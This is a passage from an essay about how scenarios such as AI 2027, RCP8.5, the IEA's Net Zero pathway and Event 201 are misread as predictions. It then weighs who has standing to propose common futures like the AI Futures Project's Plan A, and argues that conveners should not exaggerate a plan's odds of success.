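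One defender of the title argued that it summarised the scenario cleanly and that the alternatives would have attracted less attention. If the purpose was to get people to take the possibility of rapid progress seriously, a vaguer name might have kept the text accurate but left it without readers. Boaz Barak of OpenAI thought the year hardly mattered. He argued that nobody would hold the title against the team if AI was clearly transforming the world by the end of 2027, and that calling the scenario "AI 2029" would not have helped if it wasn't.

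Almost a million people visited the *AI 2027* website in the first few weeks, and Lifland said the response was around the 90th percentile of his expectations. It isn't clear how much the title contributed, because nobody tested another one and there were other reasons for the success. Lifland gives much of the credit to Alexander, who rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo's earlier *What 2026 Looks Like* also had a year in its title, but it did not become a newspaper story in 2021.

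Lifland thinks the name helped focus more attention on dates than the team had expected. He considers this partly good, because many readers came to believe that superintelligence could arrive soon, which was the message the team wanted to convey. The focus on dates also meant that critics could treat a missed year as a refutation of everything else. One commenter suggested renaming the scenario "If AI was 2027". Kokotajlo disliked the idea because it seemed an inefficient way to repeat what the team had said from the beginning, though he allowed that it might be necessary.

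### "2027 After All"

AI Futures Project soon replaced the later dates with earlier ones. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the estimate to about 75%. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The team defines an automated coder as AI so good that a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

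In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved their dates slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Until then, some of the forecasters had been estimating when things would actually happen, while others had been assuming that nobody would slow AI down. From August, they all forecast what would happen if progress went as fast as was technically feasible. This is a sensible question, but the answer is no longer a plain prediction, because a team campaigning for a slowdown could succeed and make the dates all too early.

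The largest change came on 10 November. METR, an organisation that measures AI's abilities, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping. If METR was right, this acceleration came five months earlier than in *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed progress substantially. In August even Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

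The update is subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The text includes the word "likely" and a condition about slowdowns, but the subtitle omits the condition and expresses little doubt. Nine days later, the news site Defense One published *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026). Its headline keeps the hedge, adding that experts say superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". Other people were changing their forecasts too, and *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects their reactions along with those of many sceptics.

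The authors gave 2027 a substantial chance throughout, lowering it and then raising it in response to new evidence. Someone who took 2027 as a firm prediction would have thought it had failed in January and recovered in November. The increase does not show that the title was a fair summary in April 2025, when the authors' medians were later than 2027. But a legislator who lost interest in AI after reading about the "delay" had much less time to prepare than the January headlines implied.

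### RCP8.5 and "business as usual"

Unlike Kokotajlo's team, climate modellers had not published a forecast. They needed common inputs so that they could compare their results, and around 2011 researchers provided four pathways for greenhouse gases up to 2100. The number in each pathway's name is the extra heating in 2100, in watts per square metre. The highest, RCP8.5, combines a population of about 12 billion with slow technological progress and heavy coal use. In an overview of the pathways, Detlef van Vuuren and colleagues (2011) warned users not to interpret them as forecasts.

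RCP8.5 was useful in research partly because it was extreme, which made its effects on the climate easier to distinguish from natural variation. But researchers who studied the effects on crops or coastlines often called the pathway "business as usual", and journalists did the same.

"Business as usual" can mean a future without new climate policies, which is a condition, or what will probably happen if people carry on as they are, which is a forecast. RCP8.5 fitted the first meaning. It was the only one of the four pathways without climate policy, so a scientist comparing action with inaction had no other choice in the set. That did not make it the most likely result of inaction. Its emissions were around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios in the research literature of the time.

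In a Nature commentary, *Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters (2020) objected to calling RCP8.5 "business as usual". They pointed out that it generally requires coal use to grow fivefold by the end of the century, which exceeds some estimates of recoverable coal. They thought current policies were leading to about 3°C of warming, compared with nearly 5°C in RCP8.5. They argued that impact researchers, policymakers and the media had all helped to turn an unlikely high-risk case into the expected one, and that many climate scientists did not know the details of the energy scenarios they were using.

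Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy (2020) disagreed in *RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions*. They found that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were within 1% of the RCP8.5 pathway, and argued that it remained the best match up to mid-century. Hausfather and Peters replied that this agreement depended heavily on estimates of land-use emissions, and that fossil fuel emissions, which matter most for the long run, were falling below the pathway. Schwalm and colleagues stood by their conclusion.

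The two sides were partly answering different questions. A pathway can match the past 15 years and still be a poor guide to 2100, because the four pathways differ most after mid-century. RCP8.5 remains useful for testing a sea wall, since the climate might respond more strongly to emissions than expected. But an economist who uses RCP8.5 to represent the world without a carbon tax will overstate the tax's benefit if emissions would have been much lower than RCP8.5 even without it.

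The label eventually gave opponents of climate policy an argument. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on "gold standard science" that cited government agencies' use of RCP8.5 as an example of misleading research. The order's objections, including the one about recoverable coal, closely resembled those that Hausfather and Peters had made five years earlier, but Hausfather and Peters had wanted better baselines in order to improve climate policy.

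### A target judged as a prediction

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises the governments of mainly rich energy-importing countries, published *Net Zero by 2050* in May 2021. Its analysts started from a world energy system with no net carbon dioxide emissions in 2050 and worked out more than 400 milestones for reaching it. They called the result one possible path to net zero. The IEA separately publishes projections of where the world is heading under governments' existing policies.

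The most quoted finding was that the pathway needed no new oil and gas fields beyond those companies had already approved. This finding depends on demand falling. In the pathway, oil consumption drops by about three-quarters, to 24 million barrels a day in 2050, and existing fields can supply that if companies keep investing in them.

Campaigners used the finding to oppose new drilling, often shortening it to the claim that the IEA had said there must be no new oil and gas. Fatih Birol, the agency's director, had come close to saying this when he told the Guardian that "there can be no new investments in oil, gas and coal", though he began the sentence with the condition that governments were serious about the climate crisis. Campaigners could reasonably use the finding to ask a government that had promised net zero how its new field fit that promise. The shortened version hides that the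 finding is no argument against drilling by a government that has not made the promise.

Oil producers attacked the pathway as though it were a bad forecast. Saudi Arabia's energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, called it "a sequel of the La La Land movie". In 2023 ExxonMobil's board opposed a shareholder proposal for a report on how the pathway would affect the company's assets, arguing that society was very unlikely to accept the fall in living standards the pathway would require. This is a fair objection to using the pathway as the company's expected future, since an accountant valuing an oilfield needs to know what oil will probably sell for. But the shareholders had asked what would happen to the company's assets if governments did act, and the objection does not address that.

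In March 2025 Birol told an energy conference in Houston that oil and gas fields needed more investment, and some commentators and oil producers treated this as a reversal. The two statements are largely consistent, because in 2021 he was describing what would be needed if demand fell quickly, and by 2025 demand was not falling. His emphasis had still changed, at a time when American Republicans were accusing the IEA of promoting an energy transition instead of giving neutral advice.

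These readers mostly understood that the pathway was a target. They disagreed about it because each group gained something by presenting it as something else. Campaigners called it an instruction, since an instruction from a respected energy agency was more useful to them than a conditional finding. Producers treated it as a failed prediction, which was easier to dismiss than a target that governments had endorsed.

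### A fictional coronavirus

On 18 October 2019 the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran a pandemic exercise in New York with the World Economic Forum and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation. Fifteen people from business, government and public health played members of an emergency board. In the scenario, a new coronavirus passes from bats to pigs to people in Brazil, spreads around the world and kills 65 million people in 18 months. The organisers named the exercise Event 201 because the world was having about 200 epidemics a year, and they wanted to prepare for the one that became a pandemic.

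Doctors in Wuhan began seeing patients with a new coronavirus about two months later. By January 2020, people on social media were sharing clips of the exercise as evidence that its organisers had predicted or planned the outbreak. The organisers had made this easier by producing realistic television reports from an invented news channel, which looked alarming out of context.

On 24 January the Hopkins centre published a statement denying that the exercise had been a prediction. It said that the organisers had said so at the time and were not now predicting 65 million deaths from the new virus. The fictional virus they had modelled had different properties from the real one. The statement clearly answered people who thought the exercise was a forecast, but those who thought it was a plan had no reason to believe the supposed planners. The conspiracy film *Plandemic: Indoctornation* featured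 the exercise in August 2020, and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., later the US health secretary, discussed it at length in a bestselling book.

The coincidence is less remarkable than it looks. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had emerged since 2002, so a coronavirus was an obvious choice. Planners hold such exercises often. The Hopkins centre had run one about an engineered virus in 2018, and the US health department ran one in 2019 about influenza spreading from China. Even if planners held only one exercise every twelve months, an outbreak starting at a random time would have a one in four chance of coming within three months after an exercise. As with the Colombian scenarios, people remember the exercise that resembled what happened and forget the others.

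Event 201 was a fairly good exercise by its own standard. Its participants discussed shortages of medical supplies, travel restrictions, economic damage and misinformation, all of which became serious problems in 2020. The resemblance may have made the suspicion worse, because a careful description of how a pandemic would unfold will look like inside knowledge after one happens.

### What went wrong, and who could have known

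A year in a title is most misleading when the title doesn't explain what the year refers to. The year in "AI 2027" could be a deadline, a prediction or a setting, and newspapers chose the most dramatic reading. The title *Net Zero by 2050* makes clear that the year is attached to a goal, and even the Saudi minister who joked about the report understood that.

Offering several scenarios helps only if readers have a real choice among them. *AI 2027* had two endings, which Lifland says was partly to avoid seeming overconfident, but both followed the same timetable up to late 2027. RCP8.5 was one of four pathways and still became the default, because it was the only one without climate policy. A second no-policy pathway with lower emissions would have made it much harder to call RCP8.5 "business as usual".

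When a famous organization publishes a scenario, more people read it and more people have a motive to misuse it. The IEA's reputation made one of its conditional sentences useful to people in disputes over oilfields. The names of Bill Gates and the World Economic Forum attracted people who were already suspicious of them. Kokotajlo's team had less institutional authority, but Kokotajlo had a good forecasting record, and journalists attributed dates to him even when they were Lifland's.

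| Case | What it was | What many people took it for | Could its makers have foreseen this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | A forecast with wide uncertainty | A confident prediction of doom in 2027 | Yes, and they partly did |
| RCP8.5 | A high-emissions exploratory pathway | The likely result of current policies | Largely |
| *Net Zero by 2050* | A normative pathway | An instruction, or an unrealistic forecast | Yes, though precautions could do little about it |
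| Event 201 | An exploratory exercise | A prediction or a plan | Only in general terms |

The *AI 2027* team had the best chance to prevent the confusion. It knew before publication that its medians were later than the year in the title, and it wrote a footnote and a subtitle because it expected readers to ask about this. Lifland told AXRP that moving the whole timetable by a year or two was a lot of work, but the team could have added one line to the first paragraph saying "Our medians are 2028 to 2031." He has since written that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer or taken the time to rewrite.

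Keywan Riahi and colleagues, who developed RCP8.5, could have foreseen part of the trouble, because their 2011 description used an ambiguous phrase, calling the pathway a relatively conservative "business as usual" case. They could hardly have known how many impact studies would use it, or how much coal's prospects would weaken over the following decade. By the mid-2010s, however, anyone reading those studies could see that calling the pathway "business as usual" had become a habit, and the researchers who repeated the label were more responsible for that than those who built the pathway.

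IEA officials knew that companies and governments used the agency's other scenarios as guides to the market, so some confusion was predictable. They labelled the pathway clearly and stated its assumptions. Birol could have repeated the condition more carefully, but an oil company would still have called the target unrealistic if it had a financial interest in doing so.

The Hopkins organisers could have expected someone to misuse their mock news clips, especially since the exercise covered misinformation, but they had no way of knowing that a real coronavirus would start spreading within weeks.

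## Who has standing to set out a common future

Plan A is a recommendation, but readers can still ask why six people should recommend a future for everyone else. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander asks what it would take to make the AI transition "one of our country's finest hours". He means the United States, but the plan would limit AI in most of the world.

This is a question of legitimacy, meaning whether the people affected have good reason to accept a process and its results. Fritz Scharpf, a political scientist who studied the European Union, distinguished two grounds for accepting a decision: the people affected had a say in it, or it serves them well. Vivien Schmidt later added a third, how fairly, openly and competently the people in charge do their work. Schmidt argued that participation and good results can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but that a fair procedure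 cannot make up for a lack of either. A biased or secretive procedure, however, can discredit both.

Scharpf and Schmidt were writing about institutions that make binding rules. Nobody has to obey a futures exercise, so the people who produce one need less standing than a government does, though they need more as their vision gains power over people who never agreed to it.

### Experts, invited guests and random citizens

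An expert-written plan does worst on inclusion. According to its front page, the AI Futures Project's scenario draws on conversations with experts at the major American AI companies and with policymakers, national security experts and AI policy leaders. These people could tell the team what was technically possible and what Washington might accept. The list includes no members of the public, and the only companies on it are American.

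The team did better on process. Its members signed their names and published their assumptions and disagreements. Hamamoto adds that the team keeps a public log of changes and says most of its money comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one large individual donor. Nobody can know how well the plan would work until governments try it, so readers have to judge it by its arguments.

A workshop of invited stakeholders can include people whose positions a small team can only guess. Friedman argues that Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Six researchers cannot settle whether any terms would satisfy both sides, but officials from the two governments might find out by talking privately. Including them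 would then improve the plan itself as well as its standing.

Workshops have their own problems with fairness. Barnett and colleagues cite research showing that participants engage unequally, and a junior official may say little in front of a chief executive. Organisers who want a coalition also choose guests for their influence, so people without influence are again left out.

An assembly of randomly chosen citizens addresses the problem of standing directly. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab held an online forum on AI chatbots with about 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, selected to resemble each country's population. Participants read briefing material, talked in small groups, questioned experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Most accepted that a chatbot could draw on past conversations or behave like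 a human, as long as users knew.

This is much more inclusive than an expert plan, and the procedure was careful. But Meta chose the subject and didn't have to follow the participants' answers. They could say how a chatbot should treat its users, which is a smaller question than whether Meta should be building more powerful AI. A random sample will also include hardly anyone who runs a data centre or could sign a treaty, so an assembly can tell a coalition what the public would accept but cannot replace the people who have to act.

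Surveys reach more countries but give people less chance to think. *Built on Shared Knowledge* describes a survey in which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a nonprofit, asked 1,041 people in 64 countries what they wanted from the wealth AI creates. That is an average of 16 people per country. A sample that size may be enough to reveal a concern that a small team had missed, but not to show what a country's people think.

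### What small groups do well

The obvious argument for a small group is expertise. Few people can work out how inspectors would detect a hidden training run, and a randomly chosen citizen would have to rely on someone who can. A small group is also faster. Plan A took about a year, and it says companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. An assembly representing every country might not agree on its own rules before the decision was made.

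Small groups can also produce more coherent plans. If two parts of a draft conflict, six authors with one person in charge can drop one part. A large committee is tempted to keep both, because each has a supporter on the committee. For example, a plan that promises both strict secrecy and full public scrutiny may please everyone who helped write it, but an inspector could not carry it out.

The best argument for letting any group publish a plan without permission, as novelists and newspaper columnists do, is that readers can reject it. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, hoped it would lead others to write alternatives. Steven Adler, another respondent whom Mowshowitz quotes, wanted critics to lay out a stronger competing vision, though he thought this would be hard.

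That argument is right about publishing, but rejecting a plan is harder than it suggests. Few people who dislike Plan A have a year and a donor's funding to write a rival, and the first detailed plan can set the terms of discussion for those that follow. Most people will also never read the text they are free to reject. Mowshowitz expects them to reduce it to a few sentences, beginning with "We should slow down AI development". A Brazilian official may have to respond to those sentences because an American senator has taken them up.

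### Who chooses the question

Conveners have influence before discussion starts because they decide what to ask, whom to invite and which options to offer. The front page of *AI 2040* presents Plans A, B, C, D and S as the main ways the US could respond to superintelligence. This makes sense for a document aimed at American policymakers, but it gives other countries minor roles. Hamamoto found that in Plan C, the UK, France, India, Australia, Japan and South Korea jointly push for a deal to prevent a sudden leap in AI, which fails because the US and China cannot agree on inspections. *AI 2040* includes no plan for what those six countries should do next.

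Séb Krier's complaint about a "monoculture" concerns this kind of choice. He wrote that when an AI safety group is asked to imagine a good future, the world it describes shows how alike its members are. He thinks they treat disputed ideas as settled, particularly the idea that advanced AI will be a single entity with its own drives. He prefers the views of Eric Drexler, a researcher who has long argued for other ways of picturing advanced AI. He also finds it unimaginative that a world with superintelligence would still rely on top-down controls, when competing or distributed institutions might serve the same purpose.

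*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues that Krier underrated the plan's originality, and cites its proposal for total research transparency as an example. It adds that the plan's scenario contains many AIs with different goals. It also argues that Plan A would spread power, because dozens of companies would catch up with the leaders and anyone could inspect the evidence behind a regulator's decision.

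The reply about originality leaves much of the complaint unanswered, because six people who agree on most things can still have a new idea. The point about spreading power bears on whether the plan would have good results, but the people it would include in 2035 had no say in what it proposed in 2026. A better defence is that the authors disagree widely about some important questions, which is evidence against groupthink. Their estimates of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a full-speed race range from 10% to 55%. They disagree much less about the assumptions Krier attacked, that superintelligence is coming and that governments should slow it down.

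In a discussion under the reply, one of the authors suggested that the central disagreement was about whether superintelligence is real, and that nearly everything else followed from it. A reader answered that they did believe in superintelligence, and that this belief was central to some of their reasons for doubting the plan. If a group assumes that every critic rejects its premise, it will not learn much from critics who accept it.

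Organisers usually try to fix a monoculture by inviting more people, but they may do so only for appearance. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues call this "participation-washing". They warn that organisations can take people's time and knowledge, often without pay, and use their presence to make a project look fair. An organiser who flies in three guests from African universities to comment on a finished scenario gains a more impressive list of names, even if their comments change nothing.

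One way to judge whether outsiders had real influence on a scenario is to ask what they could have changed. When outside experts objected to part of the Centre for Future Generations' arms-race scenario, the staff wrote a second ending. Feedback from Plan A's critics helped persuade Daniel Kokotajlo that his team should have put domestic regulation first. By that standard, a few critics with real influence are worth more than a hundred people discussing a text that nobody will revise. But both examples involve specialists, and a team can respond well to specialists without ever hearing from anyone else.

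### A dividend for Americans

The Citizen's Dividend in Plan A shows how a party's absence can affect a plan. In the story, the US government charges for permits to run AI chips and robots and pays most of the money to American adults. It also pays about 4 billion adults in other countries. According to Benzinga's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?*, China is not included because it has its own AI boom. Benzinga's launch report puts the 2035 foreign payment at $10,000, while Hamamoto, using a later version, puts it at $9,000.

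| | 2032 | 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Each American adult | $45,000 | $1 million |
| Each adult elsewhere, on average | $1,200 | $9,000 |
| American payment as a multiple of the other | 37.5 | 111 |
| Share of the money that goes abroad | 28% | 12% |
| Payment if everyone received the same | about $4,000 | about $72,000 |

The last two rows, which assume 270 million American adults, show that foreign payments are a larger part of the total than the individual amounts suggest, at least in 2032. The plan also becomes less equal as the world becomes richer. By 2035 there would be enough money to pay every adult outside China more than Americans received in 2032, but the share going abroad would have fallen by more than half.

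The authors call the foreign payments "a concession to political reality", and as a judgement about American politics this is well supported. Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* (2026) reported that Bores, a candidate for Congress, proposed an AI dividend for Americans in April 2026. In *Announcing the Center for Shared AI Prosperity*, one of the people behind that project says they would ideally want a safety net for people in every country. But they note that the United States is the country that can tax the main AI companies, and call the politics of its foreign aid "unbelievably bleak".

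Plan A ignores political reality elsewhere. Its American president admits Chinese inspectors and builds the country's new data centres in Mongolia, where China could seize them. The writers had already decided that this government would make good choices, so they could also have had it share the money more evenly. They had to make some concessions to political reality, because each further surprise makes the story harder to believe, but they chose to make this one at the expense of people who had no part in writing it.

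Several proposals suggest what a more global group might have written. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system because national schemes do not fit a global problem. Okolo, Reis and colleagues, in *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, focus on the poorer countries where most people live. They want richer countries to share economic gains, transfer technology and help others build their own abilities, while keeping dangerous capabilities from spreading. An Indian or Nigerian negotiator might care more about technology than about payments, because a foreign government can stop paying.

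An entry in an AI essay competition, published in *Guest Post*, goes further and advises India to promote the belief that the final form of AI should belong to all humankind, since even Congolese miners will have helped to create it. But it questions whether a huge global fund is the most efficient answer, and suggests that each country protect its own AI industry and use its own models. That could conflict with Plan A's limits on AI development, so a wider group might have disagreed with the plan about the slowdown as well as the money.

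Such a group would probably also have questioned how the plan divides computing power and robots. The US receives 35%, China 20% and everyone else 45%. According to Hamamoto, the 45% goes mainly to nuclear powers and to countries with data centres or chip factories. An author from Indonesia would surely have asked why owning nuclear weapons should entitle Pakistan to a larger share. A Canadian might have asked about the Chinese data centres that the plan puts in Canada. One American reader, Kyle Corbitt, doubted that Canadian voters would accept them, whatever the economic benefits.

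A wider group would not necessarily have written a better plan. Governments would bargain for their own interests, and the final text might offer so much to so many that no American president would sign it. The six authors may have been right that a smaller dividend abroad made the plan easier to accept in the United States, whose consent it needs first. But someone in Jakarta has little reason to regard the plan as a common future when it takes American voters' preferences as fixed and leaves Indonesians' preferences to be worked out later.

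### Whether conveners may overstate the odds

A convener who thinks a plan has a 10% chance of success may be tempted to say 40%. The argument for exaggerating has four premises: people are more likely to cooperate with a plan they expect to succeed, their cooperation makes success more likely, the goal is good, and nobody will discover the exaggeration or resent it. If all four are true, the exaggeration seems to help everyone.

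Expecting a plan to succeed sometimes makes people more willing to join it. This can happen in an assurance game, where each party wants to take part only if enough others do. When critics say that America or China would never agree to Plan A, Mowshowitz replies "Not with that attitude", and he has a point, since a deal that everybody considers impossible will not happen. But confidence can also weaken the incentive to join. A company that would benefit from a slowdown whether or not it took part has less reason to join if it expects the slowdown to happen anyway. Some people also support plans they consider unlikely. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Plan A, said that it wasn't likely to happen but was worth pushing for.

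Cooperation raises the odds only if it comes from people who can affect the outcome. If a thousand enthusiastic readers come to believe that a treaty is likely, the Chinese government may not change its position. The size of the increase also matters. Suppose ten companies would each join a scheme only if it had at least a 30% chance of success. The true chance is 10%, and it would rise to 15% if they all joined. A convener who says 40% gets them to join and does improve the odds, but all ten companies are now in a scheme they would have turned down if they had known its real chance of success.

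Suppose instead that the chance would rise to 40% if all the companies joined. The convener could then truthfully tell them so and ask each to promise to join if the others do. So the convener can win companies over without lying when cooperation would make the high figure true, and when it wouldn't, the lie leads them into a bad bargain by their own standards. Honesty could still fail if companies don't believe the statement or don't have time to exchange promises, but the argument for exaggeration is much weaker than it first looked.

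Conveners are less able to judge whether their goal is good than to judge any of their other premises. Krier thinks Plan A would hand governments the tools of repression, while Plan A argues that its proposals may prevent human extinction. If Plan A exaggerated its odds of success, it would weaken one of the checks on its own mistakes, since people who doubt a goal often decline to join because success seems too unlikely to justify the effort. High stakes don't justify exaggeration either. Anyone who sincerely thought America had to win could use the same defense for Sam Altman's 2017 warning to American officials about a Chinese AGI project, which one official later judged to be a sales pitch. If every group that fears a catastrophe is allowed to exaggerate, officials will have to discount all their warnings, including the one that is right.

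An exaggeration would also be hard to keep secret. Suppose it raises the chance of a deal from 10% to 12% if nobody notices, but lowers it to 5% if somebody does. It then helps only if the chance of discovery is below two in seven, or about 29%. For an AI treaty, discovery seems likelier than that. Anyone can look up public forecasts, and a convener who had been saying 40% would have trouble explaining the 9% that Metaculus forecasters gave a US-China agreement. The loss could also be large, because a campaign for verified promises between suspicious governments depends on people believing what it tells them.

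Even an exaggeration that nobody discovers is open to the objection that people can't properly agree to the sacrifices of joining if someone has given them false odds. A convener who gives a figure of 40% is asking people to use it in a decision, whereas players know what a football coach's promise to win is for and discount it. This difference answers the defense that leaders always talk this way. The convener also couldn't announce a policy of inflating such figures, because people would then stop believing them.

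Plan A did not take this route. Five of its authors put the chance of the plan happening at only 3–15%, according to Hamamoto. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen. The front page does say of the decision to argue for something good that "If enough people do likewise, it can happen." This appeals to the power of belief, but it does not promise that enough people will do so.

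### Companies' visions

AI companies also describe common futures, and they have more power to bring them about. In *AI in America* (2025), an economic blueprint for the US, OpenAI promises that "if done right" developers will thrive alongside companies of all sizes. Hamamoto reports that in July 2026 Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, described an economy in 2040 in which AI accounts for about a fifth of world output. Elon Musk has said that SpaceX, which wants to put AI data centres in orbit, will be worth more than the rest of Earth "if we accomplish our goals".

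The people who back these visions risk different things. Investors can sensibly back a long shot because they can spread their money across many companies, but they need to know it is a long shot. American securities law gives companies some protection for statements about the future that come with meaningful warnings. Musk's "if" is a warning of a sort, but someone deciding what to pay for a share needs to know how likely he is to achieve those goals. Employees are more exposed, since they may stake several years of work and much of their savings on one employer. Governments that believe a vision may offer land, electricity or contracts, and taxpayers will bear part of the cost if it fails.

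A company can hardly defend its vision by saying that people outside the company are free to reject it. If a town or a foreign government does so, the company can often go ahead somewhere else with its investors' money, whereas Plan A has no effect if everyone ignores it. Companies therefore need at least as much standing as a small nonprofit to set out a common future, and usually more.

OpenAI's industrial policy proposals of April 2026 show who can be left out of a plan for a common future. *Sam Altman Says AI Will Soon Cause Widespread Job Loss* (Small, 2026) reports that the 13-page plan would create a national fund, partly paid for by AI companies, to give every American a stake in the growth AI brings. OpenAI's stated mission is to benefit all of humanity, but the fund would cover only Americans, as would most of the Plan A dividend. OpenAI can't justify this by saying it wrote only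 about what Congress might pass, because it could share some of its own gains abroad. Moneywise quotes a passage saying that "policymakers and AI companies should work together" on how to pay for the fund. That would give the companies a part in deciding how much they owe, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention the citizens who would own the fund.

*Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, from the related OpenAI Foundation, is more specific about process. The Foundation wants to turn such ideas into designs that people can test, with clear answers about who would pay, who would run them and what could go wrong. This would let outsiders check the work, although an organisation with an interest in the results would still fund the testing.

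Anthropic has published economic scenarios to 2030 without probabilities, and says they are "not predictions". An online tool lets readers see how different assumptions about AI would affect wages and unemployment. This is fairly open as an exploratory exercise, because a sceptic can enter slower progress and see the result. But Anthropic also sells the technology and lobbies governments on how to regulate it, so readers have reason to ask which assumptions the tool leaves out.

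In its reply to Krier, the Plan A team urged Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to write their own internally coherent visions. A company that did this would have to say, year by year, who controls its systems, what happens to people whose jobs disappear, and what it does if a rival refuses to slow down. It would also have to decide whether to give probabilities for the outcomes it describes. Executives have a reason not to, since a low chance of success could frighten investors and a high chance of mass unemployment could lead regulators to intervene.

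## Ways to keep a vision from being taken for a forecast

An AI company that publishes a vision must decide whether to state how likely it is. Climate researchers have argued about the same question since 2001, and their dispute is a good guide to the uses and limits of stating odds. Authors can also label a vision as such, list its aims separately from their expectations, write several stories, leave out dates, or attach forecasting questions. Researchers have tested few of these safeguards on scenarios, so much of the evidence comes from related fields.

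### Whether to state the odds

In 2000 the United Nations' Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions in the 21st century. Its *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* gives none of them a probability and describes none as a best guess. The choice of scenario mattered a great deal, since emissions in 2100 were nearly six times as high in one prominent scenario as in another.

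The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that if scenario authors didn't assign probabilities, readers would supply their own, with less knowledge of the scenarios. According to *Not all carbon dioxide emission scenarios are equally likely* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2019), he later pointed out that it is useless to tell policymakers a meteorite can destroy the Earth without saying how likely that is.

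Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that scientists should study all the potential outcomes instead of guessing which is most likely. Emissions depend on people's choices, and the two researchers argued that a probability for such choices does not mean what it means in the natural sciences, where researchers can repeat an experiment and count the results.

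Readers were already doing what Schneider expected. Fifteen days after the reply appeared, Tom Wigley and Sarah Raper published projections of global warming in Science. They needed probabilities for emissions, found none in the IPCC report, and treated 35 of its scenarios as equally likely. Under that rule, the odds depend on how many scenarios of each kind the modellers wrote. If 10 of the 35 scenarios have high emissions, the probability of high emissions is 29%. Adding five more high-emissions scenarios would raise it to 38% without any new evidence about the world.

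*Global-Change Scenarios*, a report for the US Climate Change Science Program, reviews the arguments for and against assigning probabilities to scenarios. One argument against is "reflexivity": people may read an estimate of what they will do and then do something else. The report says this probably matters little for global emissions, because few readers can change them. It adds that even a scenario without a stated probability implies that someone thought it likely enough to consider. It finds the case for probabilities strongest when a scenario mainly projects one quantity and weakest when the scenario is a complicated story. But it argues that stated likelihoods become more valuable when there are more readers and they have less chance to question the authors.

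A forecast can change the behaviour it predicts, which is a bigger problem for a coalition than for climate modellers. If an American and a Chinese negotiator both read that an agreement has a 10% chance, that estimate of their own behaviour may discourage them. Authors can partly avoid this by stating conditional odds, such as the chance that inspectors would find a hidden data centre if both governments signed. That chance does not depend on anyone's willingness to sign, and it is probably more useful to the negotiators.

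Three years after his reply to Schneider, Nakicenovic co-wrote *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004), which suggested starting with the available policies instead of the probabilities. Analysts run a policy through many scenarios, find those in which it does badly, and work out how likely these would have to be to justify choosing something else. If a slowdown in AI is worthwhile only when the chance that superintelligence comes soon is above 30%, a senator has to decide whether the chance is above 30%, but not whether it is 45% or 60%.

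This narrows the disagreement but doesn't remove it, because some people put the chance at 5%. Lempert and colleagues also concede that analysts must still use judgement to choose which models and policies to compare. Another reason they distrusted expert probabilities was that officials tend to believe the ones that suit their values. That is a real danger, but officials can be just as selective about scenarios without probabilities.

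Ho and colleagues tested whether experts really had no view of the odds. In their first study, they recruited 44 people at a workshop, mostly developers or users of a newer set of climate scenarios, and divided possible emissions in 2100 into six ranges. Participants compared the ranges two at a time, judging how much likelier one was than the other. This method avoids the error Tetlock's experts made when they gave probabilities that added up to far more than 100%. The 38 experts whose answers were consistent enough to analyse disagreed widely, but they clearly did not think all levels of emissions equally likely.

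Detlef van Vuuren, one of the researchers in that study, also led the design of the latest climate scenarios. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) again give no probabilities, because estimating them takes subjective judgements that many researchers don't share. But they now rank scenarios roughly by likelihood. They define a plausible scenario as one with a "non-negligible likelihood", describe the highest emissions in the previous set as implausible, and expect readers to find their new highest and lowest scenarios less likely than the ones in between. EDHEC Climate Institute's *How to Assign Probabilities to Climate Scenarios* (2025) argues that the lack of probabilities strongly limits what investors can do with scenarios, since the price of an asset depends on how likely each outcome is.

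An AI vision should give odds for a few events with clear answers, such as whether two governments will sign an agreement by a certain date, and not for the whole story. The drawback is that opponents will quote a low figure. Plan A includes odds despite this, though it puts them in a supplement that many readers will never open.

### What a label can do

The AI Futures Project says in its announcement that its plan is called Plan A "because it's a recommendation, not a prediction". Such an explicit label takes almost no effort to add, and leaving it out would be hard to defend. It is less clear how much the label changes what readers believe.

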